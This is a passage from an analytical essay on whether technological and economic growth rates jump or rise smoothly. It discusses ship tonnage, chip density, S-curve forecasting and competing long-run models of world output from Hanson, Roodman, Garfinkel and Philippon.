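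The group's figures also show the growth rate rising. The record tonnage grew by about 0.3% a year between 1701 and 1804, by 0.8% a year between 1804 and 1852, and by about 5% a year between 1852 and 1863. If the trend is treated as exponential, the growth rate jumped at least twice.

But AI Impacts found that a type of hyperbola fits the same ships, and none of them was more than ten years ahead of this curve. The reciprocal of the cube of the tonnage, 1/x³, falls roughly linearly over time. This implies that the growth rate is proportional to the cube of the tonnage, so it rises eightfold when tonnage doubles. If the curve is right, the growth of the navy's ships accelerated continuously, without notable jumps in level or steps in rate.

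The evidence for this reading is strongest for the earlier ships. The *Ville de Paris* of 1795, the *Hibernia* of 1804 and the *Queen* were 25 to 41 years ahead when measured against the original baseline, but AI Impacts found no dramatically different technology in any of them. The lack of an apparent cause for these three jumps is a reason to suspect the baseline.

The hyperbola is much less convincing for the later ships, because it goes to infinity in about 1869. It predicts ships of every size by then, so a ship launched in 1860 can't be more than about nine years ahead of the curve, however big it is, and the *Warrior* comes out nine years ahead. The curve would hide a real jump at this point, and there may well have been one, since the *Warrior* was one of the first two iron-hulled, armour-plated warships, and wooden ships were already close to the limits of their material.

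The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, is an even more extreme example, with about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. It was 416 years ahead of the navy's exponential trend and 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, the most that was possible at that date. Sempere used the length of passenger ships and counted the years until a longer one appeared, which gives a lead of 41 years.

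The hyperbola's success is also partly due to hindsight, because AI Impacts chose the third power after seeing that it put the points in a fairly straight line. With a plain hyperbola, in which 1/x decreases linearly, the *Warrior* is still about 40 years ahead.

So we can't tell from the tonnages alone whether the navy's ships jumped. A jump is a departure from an assumed curve, and a flexible enough curve can fit almost any jump. A forecaster can, however, look for a separate cause, such as the iron hull, and check whether the curve still fits later data. The hyperbola doesn't. It predicts infinitely large ships in 1869, but the last ship in the series, the *Inflexible*, launched in 1876, measured 8,946 tons. The hyperbola removes the upward jumps before 1869 but requires a far larger downward jump afterwards, when a growth rate that was approaching infinity had to fall to a feasible level.

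## What the records of individual technologies show

Some technologies have fuller records than the Royal Navy's ships. Some researchers have compared how well different curves fit the same data, instead of choosing one curve in advance, and they find that measured growth rates change. Critics reply that the changes average out over time, or that they depend on what the researcher chose to measure.

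### Six waves of chip density

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, by Burg and Ausubel, counts transistors per square millimetre rather than per chip, which excludes growth from making chips bigger. For each year from 1959 to 2013, it uses the densest chip made by Fairchild or, later, Intel.

Their first model, which they treat as the mathematical form of Moore's law, is a stepwise exponential in which density follows T = aeʳᵗ, with a new a and a new rate constant r in each phase. A single phase gives a plain exponential, and each additional phase adds one rate step. In their two-phase fit, density doubles every 17 months from 1959 and every 33 months from 1973, so g falls from 0.49 to 0.25 a year.

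The number of transistors per chip grew faster than their density because chip area also doubled about every 8.3 years. The number doubled every 14 months at first and later every 25 months. In the second phase, density grew at a rate of 0.25 a year and area at 0.08. These add up to 0.33 for the transistor count, which matches the 25-month doubling time.

Burg and Ausubel give no fit score for a single exponential, but it can't fit more closely than the two-phase model, which includes it as a special case. Even the two-phase model fits poorly. Every chip since 1999 is denser than the model predicts, and the errors in neighbouring years are similar, which suggests that the curve has the wrong shape.

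They then tried sums of S-curves, each curve with its own ceiling. They compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The two-phase exponential scores −26, the sum of two S-curves −40 and the sum of six −46.

In the six-wave version, density grows at a rate constant of about 0.8 per year during an upswing, doubling about every ten months. Each upswing lasts about six years and is followed by at least three years of almost no growth. On this account, density grew quickly for only about two-thirds of the transistor's history.

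The table gives the fitted waves. The last two columns come from dividing each ceiling by the previous one and spreading the rise over the years between the two waves' midpoints.

| Midpoint of the wave | Ceiling, transistors per mm² | Rise over the previous ceiling | Average doubling time since the previous midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 18 | | |
| 1972 | 350 | 19-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1980 | 2,800 | 8-fold | 2.6 years |
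| 1991 | 31,000 | 11-fold | 3.2 years |
| 1999 | 680,000 | 22-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2008 | 8.9 million | 13-fold | 2.4 years |

The paper prints a far higher ceiling for the last wave, but the confidence interval shows that this is a misprint. The abstract describes every wave as at least tenfold, which slightly overstates the third.

The last column ranges from 1.4 to 3.2 years. It would be roughly constant if the growth rate only alternated between fast and slow around a fixed average. The fitted midpoints are uncertain by about a year each, which is too little to explain the range. So if the six-wave model is right, the growth rate had both short-term spikes and changes in its longer-term average.

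The six-curve model may not be right in detail. It uses eighteen parameters, three for each S-curve, to fit at most 55 yearly data points. The score penalises extra parameters, but it assumes that the errors are independent, and Burg and Ausubel found that the errors of the exponential model were not. Their algorithm was also built to find plateaus, since it searched for steep stretches followed by at least four nearly flat years.

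The plateaus may also reflect the timing of Intel's releases more than the pace of its engineering. The data track the density of the densest chip on sale, which stays flat in any year when Intel releases nothing denser, even if its laboratories make progress. Burg and Ausubel similarly say that pauses make economic sense, because a company has to earn back its research spending by selling products based on established technology.

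The paper matches the waves to inventions, including the metal-oxide-semiconductor transistor, the silicon gate and lithography with deep ultraviolet lasers. These are plausible causes, but they were chosen after the curves were fitted, and the match is sometimes loose. For example, the paper links the 80486 processor, released in 1989, to the wave centred on 1999.

The fall in the average rate in the early 1970s is the better-supported change. It appears even in the model that Burg and Ausubel reject, and Moore gave an engineering reason for a slowdown at the time. Depending on the model, the same 55 years of data can be described as having one change of rate, two waves or six waves, but none of the three models has a constant rate.

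### Steps and waits

Chips are only one technology, and Burg and Ausubel fitted their curves to the whole record without testing a forecast. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) studied more technologies and tested forecasts in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*. They collected 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets: outdoor lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. In each market they tracked the quality that buyers cared about most, such as light per watt for lamps or stored energy per kilogram for batteries.

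Their model is called Step and Wait, or SAW. A step is any improvement, however small, in the best product on sale that uses the technology. A wait is the time until the next step, during which the model keeps performance constant. The sizes of the steps and the lengths of the waits are random, and each technology has its own typical values. The model estimates these values partly from the technology's own record and partly from the other technologies, so it can forecast even a technology with few recorded steps.

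The long-run growth rate is the average step, measured as a change in ln x, divided by the average wait. Two technologies can therefore reach similar rates in very different ways:

| Technology | Typical step | Typical wait | Long-run g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 12% | 19.7 years | 0.01 |
| LED lamps | 40% | 3.6 years | 0.09 |
| Optical storage | 260% | 10.8 years | 0.12 |
| LCD monitors | 65% | 3.3 years | 0.15 |
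| Magnetic storage | 42% | 1.3 years | 0.28 |

Optical storage and LCD monitors improved at similar average rates. But a five-year period would usually include one or two steps for monitors and might include none for optical storage, so a five-year forecast for optical storage depends mostly on whether a step occurs.

Sood and colleagues tested the model by forecasting the last five years of each record, up to 2009, using only the earlier data. They tested rival models the same way, including exponential growth, several S-curves and a naive forecast of no change. They also shifted the rival curves to pass through the last data point before the forecast period, so an exponential forecast started at the right level and only its slope could be wrong.

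The exponential had a median error of 0.45 in ln x, so it was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The forecast of no change had an error of 0.24, a factor of about 1.3, and SAW's error was slightly lower, at 0.20. Adding information such as a technology's age and the number of its competitors reduced SAW's error to 0.13 and the exponential's to 0.30.

Over five years, assuming no growth worked better than extending the old growth rate, because many of the technologies go four or five years or more between improvements. SAW's median error was zero for the first two test years, so at least half of them hadn't yet improved. They hadn't stopped improving for good, though, and over twenty years a forecast of no change would do much worse.

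This single test, mostly of slow technologies over the same few years, is not enough to dismiss exponential forecasts in general. With the additional information, SAW was the best model or tied for best in only 10 of the 25 technologies. For LED lamps, every model was wrong by a factor of at least three.

The LED result partly supports Niazi's view that trends fail to predict the great changes. But the rest of the study counts against his claim that nobody can model discontinuous growth. SAW, which treats the timing and size of each step as random, forecast more accurately than the smooth curves.

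Each step in the model is a jump in the level of performance, and the long-run growth rate stays the same unless the technology's circumstances change. The flat stretches between steps result partly from how progress is defined. A record of the best product on sale always looks like a staircase if you plot it finely enough, and Sood and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no minor improvements between steps. Their results are therefore good evidence that progress is uneven, but weaker evidence that the underlying growth rate jumps.

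They do, however, find that the expected rate changes in some circumstances. As more technologies compete in a market, steps become smaller and less frequent, possibly because the technologies share a limited supply of money and researchers. Newer technologies also tend to improve faster than older ones. A market's growth rate can therefore change when a new technology takes over, even if each technology improves at a steady rate.

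### Trends that broke

Some changes in growth rate are large enough to see without a statistical model. The clearest is in processor clock speed, the number of basic cycles a processor completes each second. Personal computers ran at about 5 megahertz in 1981, and processors had reached about 2 gigahertz by 2000, a 400-fold increase, or 37% a year. Speeds levelled off at around 3.5 gigahertz from about 2002, and in 2026 processors still run at a few gigahertz, whereas growth at the old rate would have taken them past 7,000 gigahertz.

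The cause was heat. For decades, engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without using more power per square millimetre, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less power. At very small sizes, current began to leak, this scaling stopped working, and cooling a faster chip became too expensive. The growth rate fell from about 0.32 a year to nearly zero and hasn't recovered in more than twenty years, so this is a rate step rather than a nadir.

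Manufacturers responded by putting several processors, called cores, on one chip. This greatly speeds up work that can be split among the cores, but not a single chain of calculations. The fastest supercomputers combine huge numbers of processors, and their speed rose about a trillionfold between 1965 and 2015, although the growth may have slowed towards the end. The trend therefore broke only for work that couldn't be divided among processors.

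Hard disks are a less certain case. Kryder's law is the claim that the amount of data stored per square inch doubles every 13 months. Sood and colleagues cite another estimate from the 1990s of 60% growth a year, which would double density about every 18 months. In their own data, which begin in 1937, magnetic storage took 28 months to double.

All three figures could be right for different years. If density grew slowly for decades and then much faster, a recent sample would give a shorter doubling time than the whole record. But the sources may also have selected different products. Sood and colleagues fitted one rate to the whole series, so their figure can't show when the rate changed or whether it changed abruptly. A forecaster who relied on Kryder's law would have used a g of 0.64, about twice the long-run average they found.

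The same caution applies to Moore's law. Its eighteen-month version has a g of 0.46. When Sood and colleagues fitted exponentials to the 25 technologies, only fibre optics and wireless data transfer came close to or exceeded this rate.

Rates of improvement can also rise. One of the better-known examples of a rate spike is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell fairly steadily until around 2008, when laboratories moved to machines that read very large numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. The cost then fell much faster for several years before the decline slowed again.

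### How S-curves can add up to a steady trend

Kurzweil's successive S-curves form a smooth trend only if engineers move to a new technology before the old one reaches its limits. Companies have a strong reason to do this, since a firm that waits until its technology has stopped improving will lose customers to one that has already moved.

A small example shows when this works. Suppose that a new technology arrives every ten years, and that each follows an S-curve with a ceiling ten times as high as the last one's. Add up what they all deliver, as one might add up the capacity of a country's computers. The total grows tenfold per decade, or 26% a year on average. How steady the growth is depends on how long each technology takes to mature:

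| Time each technology takes to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling | Growth in the slowest year | Growth in the fastest year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 years | 24% | 28% |
| 6 years | 10% | 47% |
| 3 years | 0.5% | 112% |

When the technologies mature slowly, each one starts contributing while the previous one is still growing, so the total looks almost exactly exponential even though no single technology grows exponentially. When they mature quickly, the total more than doubles in some years and hardly grows in others. Average growth over a decade is the same in all three cases.

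Growth also looks less steady if we record only the best technology available instead of the total. In the middle row, growth in the slowest year is then about 0.6% instead of 10%, because the new technology does not appear in the record until it overtakes the old one. In the year after it does, the record rises by about 90%. Burg and Ausubel recorded the best product on sale, as did Sood and colleagues.

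Stacked S-curves can explain a long, steady trend, but they don't guarantee one. The example produces a steady trend because each new technology arrives ten years after the last and is ten times better. If the next one arrives ten years late, or is only twice as good, the average growth rate falls. Kurzweil points to five successive computing technologies, but that is a short record from which to infer that a sixth will arrive on time.

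### Modis's objection

Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent much of his career fitting S-curves, thinks Kurzweil's larger trend will level off too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) titles one section "There are No Exponentials. There are Only S-Curves" and argues that a series of S-curves fits inside a larger S-curve with its own ceiling.

His model is the logistic curve, in which growth depends both on the size already reached and on the room left to grow. If x is the quantity and M its ceiling, the growth rate is

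g = α(1 − x/M)

where α is the rate at the start. While x is small compared with M, g is almost equal to α, and the curve looks exponential. When x reaches 13% of the ceiling, g has fallen by only 13%. A quantity that used to double every two years would now be growing at a pace that doubles it every 2.3 years, which a forecaster could easily miss. Yet there is less than an eightfold increase left.

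Modis gives the example of oil production in the United States. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential fits cumulative production about as well as an S-curve does, so the data from those years gave little indication of which curve was right. The curves then separate, at about 20% of the S-curve's ceiling.

This is a serious problem for trend extrapolation, but it isn't an argument for jumps, because the growth rate of a logistic curve declines gradually. A logistic curve for clock speed that passes through the 1981 and 2000 values and levels off at 3.5 gigahertz would have reached only about 2.6 gigahertz in 2002 and come within 5% of the ceiling in about 2007. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that growth in clock speed stopped more abruptly than a simple logistic curve allows.

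Modis and Kurzweil disagree less about the larger trend than it seems. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of the history of long-term technology predictions, reports Kurzweil's view that they differ only on how long the S-curves will take to level off. It also points out that belief in S-curves needs as much scrutiny as belief in exponentials.

It is hard to tell from early data where a curve will level off, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exponential whatever its ceiling. In a 2005 analysis that he still defended in 2012, for example, Modis put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72% of the population. More than 90% of Americans now use the internet.

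On Moore's law, Modis argued in 2012 that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow less than eightfold before it stopped rising. His latest example, an Intel processor, had about three billion, so the limit would be about 25 billion. *Neuromorphic engineering*, a 2024 article on brain-inspired computing, gives 200 billion for a modern graphics processor. The comparison isn't quite like for like, since Modis was fitting general-purpose processors and not graphics chips, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the limit he expected.

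His argument about S-curves has held up better. *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), an online version of his case, points out that a series of S-curves has periods of slow growth between one rise and the next. The trend Kurzweil describes is smooth only if each new technology is well under way before the last one flattens, and nothing in the mathematics ensures this.

### Which measure to use

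In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil argues that the number of transistors on a chip was never the right measure, because it describes only one of the technologies behind computing power per dollar. He says growth in computing power per dollar was still speeding up.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Ilkka Tuomi looks closely at the chips and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that Moore's law can't end because it "never was valid", and that it seemed to hold because people kept changing what it meant and choosing data that suited it.

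Moore's 1965 forecast was for the chips with the lowest cost per component, but in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips that anyone had made, which can have far more components than the chips most customers buy. In a chart that Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips had between a tenth and a thousandth of the components that the trend line indicated.

Tuomi also found an inconsistency in Moore's 1975 talk. Moore plotted the latest chip at about 32,000 components, but then explained the growth as if it had 64,000. With the lower figure, clever design would account for a factor of 50 rather than 100. But the correction makes little difference to Moore's forecast, which relied on larger chips and finer lines.

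Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, adds that the products on the chart also changed. By the late 1970s, the industry was tracking the trend with memory chips, which are easy to design and very dense because they repeat the same small cell many times. Microprocessors, which would have fallen below the line, dropped out of the charts for a while. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws that replaced one another as the industry changed.

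If forecasters switch to a new measure whenever the old one slows down, they will always have a steady trend to show. AI Impacts' survey has the opposite selection problem, since it looked for abrupt changes and found some. Kurzweil's choice of measure weakens his case somewhat, because he dismisses internet users, national output and transistor counts as irrelevant to his law and keeps a measure he already knows to be smooth. But he has a reason to prefer it, since someone running a large calculation cares about how much computing the money will buy, not how many transistors are used.

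Tuomi and Kurzweil can both be largely right. Tuomi's evidence shows that no single rate describes chips from 1959 onwards, while Kurzweil's claim is about the cost of computing, which also depends on many things besides chips. A change of rate in one component doesn't have to appear in the total if other components speed up.

Transistor counts have still doubled about every two years when recent chips are included. They rose from 2,300 in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 200 billion in 2024, which is about 26.4 doublings in 53 years. But if chip area kept growing as it did in Burg and Ausubel's data, about 6.4 of those doublings came from larger chips. The other 20 would then have come from higher density, which doubled every 2.7 years. During the same period, clock speeds grew rapidly for three decades and then stopped rising.

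Including software changes the measured growth rate again. In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988. By 2003, it took about one minute, a speedup of 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The rate constant was 0.46 a year for processor speed and 1.17 for the speed of solving the problem. Better algorithms alone would have given 0.71. Kurzweil chose a spectacular example, and many programs gained much less from better algorithms, so neither 1.17 nor 0.71 is the growth rate of computing in general.

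## Long-run growth: separate exponential eras or one accelerating curve

The largest claimed jumps in a growth rate are those of the world economy. World output probably took more than a hundred thousand years to double in early prehistory, and it most recently doubled between 2000 and 2019. Historians usually credit most of the change to the spread of farming and the industrial revolution. If each raised the growth rate abruptly and permanently, they are the largest such jumps on record, and a third could follow. But the growth rate may instead have risen with the size of the economy throughout, in which case both episodes are parts of one accelerating curve.

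### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised until 2000) fits exponentials to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who derived them from population. While people lived close to subsistence, output grew mainly because there were more people, so population gives a rough measure of output. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson used only two population estimates, about ten thousand people two million years ago and about half a million some 750,000 years ago.

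In his simplest model, world output is the sum of several sectors, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. The growth rate of the total is the average of the sectors' rates, weighted by their size. It stays close to the slowest rate while the slowest sector is nearly the whole economy, then rises as a faster sector's share grows. Overall growth can therefore speed up a hundredfold without any sector's rate changing.

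Hanson needed four sectors to get a good fit, and he had no convincing interpretation for the third. It seemed to be needed only because the transition to industry was slower than a sum of three exponentials allows. He therefore tried another way of combining two sectors, x and y, which economists call a CES (constant elasticity of substitution) form: (xᵃ + yᵃ) to the power 1/a. If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. The economy switches to the faster sector almost instantly if a is large, and very gradually if a is close to 0. With this form, three sectors were enough for a good fit.

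| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest sector from | Doubling time, CES | Largest sector from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unidentified | 58 years | 1730 | | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The fitted a is 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson's explanation for the difference is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied better tools to farmers. With these values, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years. Industry's weight makes the same rise in about 430 years, from around 1800 to the 2230s.

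These changes are abrupt only by the standards of the previous era. The 2,400 years are about 1% of the hunting economy's doubling time, and the 430 years are about half of the farming economy's. Nobody living through either transition would have noticed a sudden change in the growth rate.

Both models miss the data by less than 2% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola Hanson could fit, which goes to infinity in 2004. This comparison favors his models, because each has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. His hindcast, which uses only data up to 1900, is a fairer test. The sum of four exponentials predicts that output would grow 35-fold during the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. The CES model, which Hanson prefers, predicts only 22-fold growth because it puts the arrival of industry 40 years too late.

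Both models have overpredicted growth since then. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, but with Hanson's fitted values, the first model predicts about 2.4-fold growth and the second 2.7-fold. The industrial mode's 6.3-year doubling time is a projection. The world economy has never doubled that fast, and the CES model reaches this rate only after the transition ends.

### Predicting the next mode

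Hanson then assumed that future transitions would resemble past ones. In the CES model, the farming economy doubled about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and industry doubles about 140 times as fast as farming. For a third ratio, he went back before the human economy to the brain size of the largest-brained animals, which doubled roughly every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.1 weeks, respectively.

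The close agreement is less impressive than it looks, because one of the three ratios compares economic output with brain size and another depends on a doubling time that nobody has observed. The sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well, but applying the same reasoning to it gives doubling times between about 2.6 weeks and four years.

The date of the next growth mode is even less certain. Output doubled 8.9 times in the hunting era and 7.6 times in the farming era. If the industrial era lasted for as many doublings, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson got 2072 by using the sixteen doublings of brain size instead, and dates from 2067 to 2120 by counting doublings differently. In the abstract of his final version, Hanson (2000) claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

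His model also explains the start of each era poorly. David Roodman, an economic researcher who has built a rival model, points out that the sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every future revolution was already under way two million years ago but was too small to notice. In 50,000 BC, for example, the farming sector would have supported less than a billionth of a person.

To get around this, Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, or that people may get more chances to discover one as the economy grows. But then the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, which brings his view close to the rival one of a single accelerating curve. The remaining difference is whether the growth rate rises in steps or smoothly.

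### A growth rate that rises with output

In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of why population growth sped up as population increased. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and for most of history more output meant more people. Kremer fitted this model to population estimates going back a million years.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the same idea to world output. Leaving out the random part, his growth equation is essentially

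g = syᴮ

where y is world output, g is its growth rate and s is a constant. This is another form of dA/dt = kAʳ, with r equal to 1 + B, so growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2ᴮ. If B is below 0, growth slows as the economy gets bigger.

Roodman estimates from data since 10,000 BC that the exponent B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output would then raise the growth rate by about 46%. This feedback is much weaker than Kremer's for population, where the exponent is about 1, but output would still reach infinity in a finite time.

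Roodman illustrates the feedback with a simple example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation it invests enough to double all of them. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four. The economy can now invest four times as much, adding four units of each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output grows ninefold, to 36. Without the improvement in technology, growth wouldn't accelerate.

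Roodman's full model adds a random shock at every moment, with lasting effects. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, output stays lower, so growth stays slower too. Roodman ran twenty simulated histories from 10,000 BC. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one of them and had still not exploded by AD 5000 in others. Actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations.

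In model runs that start from 2019, the median date of infinite output is 2047, and the probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹. Roodman doesn't believe output will become infinite. He interprets the result as a sign that the economy is unstable and could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources.

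The predicted date is based on a higher growth rate than the world economy actually has. In the equation, output becomes infinite in 1/(Bg) years, where g is the current growth rate, so an explosion in 28 years with B at 0.55 requires g to be about 0.065 a year. World output has been growing at about 0.037 a year, which would put the explosion about 50 years away, in 2069. The model's growth rate is too high because the model calculates it from the level of output and ignores recent growth.

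*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), an account for general readers, tests whether the industrial revolution was an ordinary fluctuation around the curve. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, adding the intervening data each time, output was again above the 90th percentile. One such result could easily be chance, but three in a row led him to conclude that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. Since 1990, output has been low relative to the simulations four times in a row.

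Roodman's curve is relevant to Niazi's claim that earlier trends gave no hint of the great spikes. A forecaster in 1700 who assumed a fixed growth rate would have had no reason to expect the industrial revolution. Using Roodman's curve, the same forecaster would have seen about a one-in-twenty chance that output in 1820 would be at least as high as it was. The industrial revolution would then have been much less surprising, though still unlikely.

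### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the evidence for Kremer's claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found very little. He agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he doubts that this continued a trend going back to the start of farming. He thinks a "phase transition", a single change from a slow-growing kind of economy to a fast-growing one, explains the data at least as well.

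Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied under the post. He accepted that the estimates for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show that growth was speeding up, since an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could change the answer. But he didn't think this favoured separate eras. A series of three exponentials has more parameters than a hyperbola, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. It also fits badly after 1500, where the data are best and growth clearly accelerates. He suspected that people take the three eras seriously only because historians traditionally divide history that way.

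Garfinkel answered by fitting a regression, g = aPᵇ, to the population data up to 1700. Here P is world population and b plays the same role as Roodman's B. The confidence interval for b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, so the data before 1700 are compatible with plain exponential growth. He added that the data were too poor for the result to carry much weight.

The interval is also too wide to count strongly against acceleration. It excludes Kremer's exponent of 1, but it only narrowly excludes Roodman's 0.55. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.4 are well inside it, and either would still make population reach infinity in finite time.

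Christiano also objected to the method. To find out whether growth sped up between the two revolutions, he preferred to compare average rates over periods as far apart as possible. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have produced a 13,000-fold increase by AD 1. The usual estimates are nearer 50-fold, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which the evidence can't rule out. The case for acceleration over those thousands of years therefore depends heavily on the world's population in AD 1, which is very uncertain.

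Garfinkel mostly tested whether the exponent b is 1. Roodman replied that the test should be whether b is above 0, since any positive value leads to a singularity, and Garfinkel agreed that this was the more important question. Roodman also complained that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had specified how the errors around their curves should behave. If the errors can follow any pattern, any curve fits. A proper test checks whether the errors are independent of one another, and those of the exponential model of Intel's chips were not.

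Garfinkel conceded this too, and said that for data from 5000 BC to 1700 he would want an estimate of b that was not significantly below 0.5. His own interval ends at about that value, so it is unclear whether the hypothesis meets his standard.

Because the quantitative evidence is so weak, Garfinkel gives more weight to history. Most of the key inventions of the industrial revolution came from Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. That is hard to explain if population drives innovation. He also argues that because farming economies got almost all their energy from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned, they faced limits that industrial economies escaped. Institutions can also hold back growth regardless of population, as a comparison of North and South Korea shows.

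Christiano replied that a long list of differences between farming and industrial societies makes a sudden change harder to explain. If seven factors affect growth and each changes at a different time, their combined effect is gradual. Garfinkel answered that these factors did change within the same few centuries, whatever the reason. Neither persuaded the other, but Garfinkel concluded that the two accounts were at least comparably plausible, and Roodman wrote that growth may well accelerate in episodes.

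### Estimates of ancient output

The participants agreed most about the weakness of the data. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying four million people by $400 each, an estimate of bare subsistence. He quotes McEvedy and Jones, who wrote a widely used atlas of historical population, on their method: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

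The assumptions used to produce such figures can create the pattern a researcher is looking for. If a demographer guesses the population at two dates several thousand years apart and assumes a constant growth rate between them, the estimates will show an exponential era. If the demographer instead assumes that population growth speeds up as societies advance, the estimates will look more like a hyperbola.

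Hanson's estimate of growth in the hunting era depends on very few numbers. Growth from ten thousand people to four million takes about 8.6 doublings, which over two million years gives his doubling time of 230,000 years. The ten thousand comes from genetic evidence, but another commenter on Garfinkel's post warned that genetic studies estimate the effective population size, a measure of genetic diversity that can be far smaller than the number of people alive. If the true number was 100,000, the doubling time becomes about 375,000 years. The hunting economy still grows hundreds of times more slowly than the farming economy, but the precise ratios Hanson used for his forecast are no longer reliable.

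Archaeologists also estimate population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains they find in each period. These records show bursts of growth in different regions at different times, often when intensive farming is thought to have begun. Garfinkel saw this as some support for separate transitions. Christiano distrusted the method because changes in how people live also change how much they leave behind.

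Even good data might not settle the question. Christiano fitted curves to simulated growth from models that are smooth apart from random noise, and found that a single simulated history often looks like two unrelated exponentials joined end to end. In a process like Roodman's, a few lucky centuries raise output, which raises the growth rate, and the result looks like the start of a new era. Researchers can't average out this luck because there has been only one actual history.

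Whether growth looks like separate eras or one curve also depends on the graph. Roodman gets his straight line by plotting time as the number of years before 2047, on a logarithmic scale. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like ripples there, partly because the scale squeezes thousands of early years into a small space. Hanson also plotted growth rates against the level of output, which avoids choosing an end date, and saw rough steps.

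### Growth by constant amounts

Hanson and Roodman disagree about whether the growth rate holds steady between revolutions or keeps rising. Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) argues that it falls for total factor productivity (TFP), which is how much an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital. The paper finds that TFP grows by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls as TFP rises. Philippon says that new ideas add to the stock of knowledge rather than multiply it (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Additive Growth*, 2022).

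If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% in the first year, but by only 1% a year once it reaches 200. A forecaster who fitted exponentials to successive periods would find a lower rate each time and might conclude that the growth rate had repeatedly dropped to a new level, even though the yearly gain was always 2. Philippon found this kind of instability in exponential fits. In ten-year forecasts of American TFP, his additive model had errors 25% to 45% smaller than an exponential model's.

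Over longer periods a single straight line doesn't fit either, so Philippon allows the yearly gain to change in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. He connects these changes with technologies that affect the whole economy. The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology and industry, links the second change to railways and the third to electric power in factories, but describes the cause of the first as less clear.

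In Roodman's equation, constant yearly gains correspond to a B of −1. If the yearly gain suddenly doubles, the growth rate doubles with it and then declines again. So each of Philippon's breaks abruptly raises the growth rate, but this effect gradually wears off, even though the larger yearly gains continue.

Marginal Revolution points out that the additive model fits TFP better than GDP, which looked exponential in advanced economies until recently. The two can differ because GDP also grows when an economy adds workers and capital. The Roots of Progress notes that the best estimates of very long-run GDP rise faster than an exponential. An additive model can reproduce that only if the breaks supply all of the acceleration. If breaks can be added wherever they improve the fit, the model has some of the same flexibility as Hanson's.

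### Expecting or excluding another jump

If Philippon is right, forecasters should expect productivity growth to slow gradually, with an upward break about once a century. They can reasonably ignore these breaks when forecasting ten years ahead, but doing so is risky over fifty years.

A forecaster who accepts Roodman's model should expect growth to speed up whenever output rises, rather than stay constant until a particular jump. The slow growth since 1990 is evidence against the model, but Roodman argues that the model still deserves some weight. Adding a small chance of explosive growth to a conventional forecast hardly changes the most likely outcome but makes extreme outcomes much more probable.

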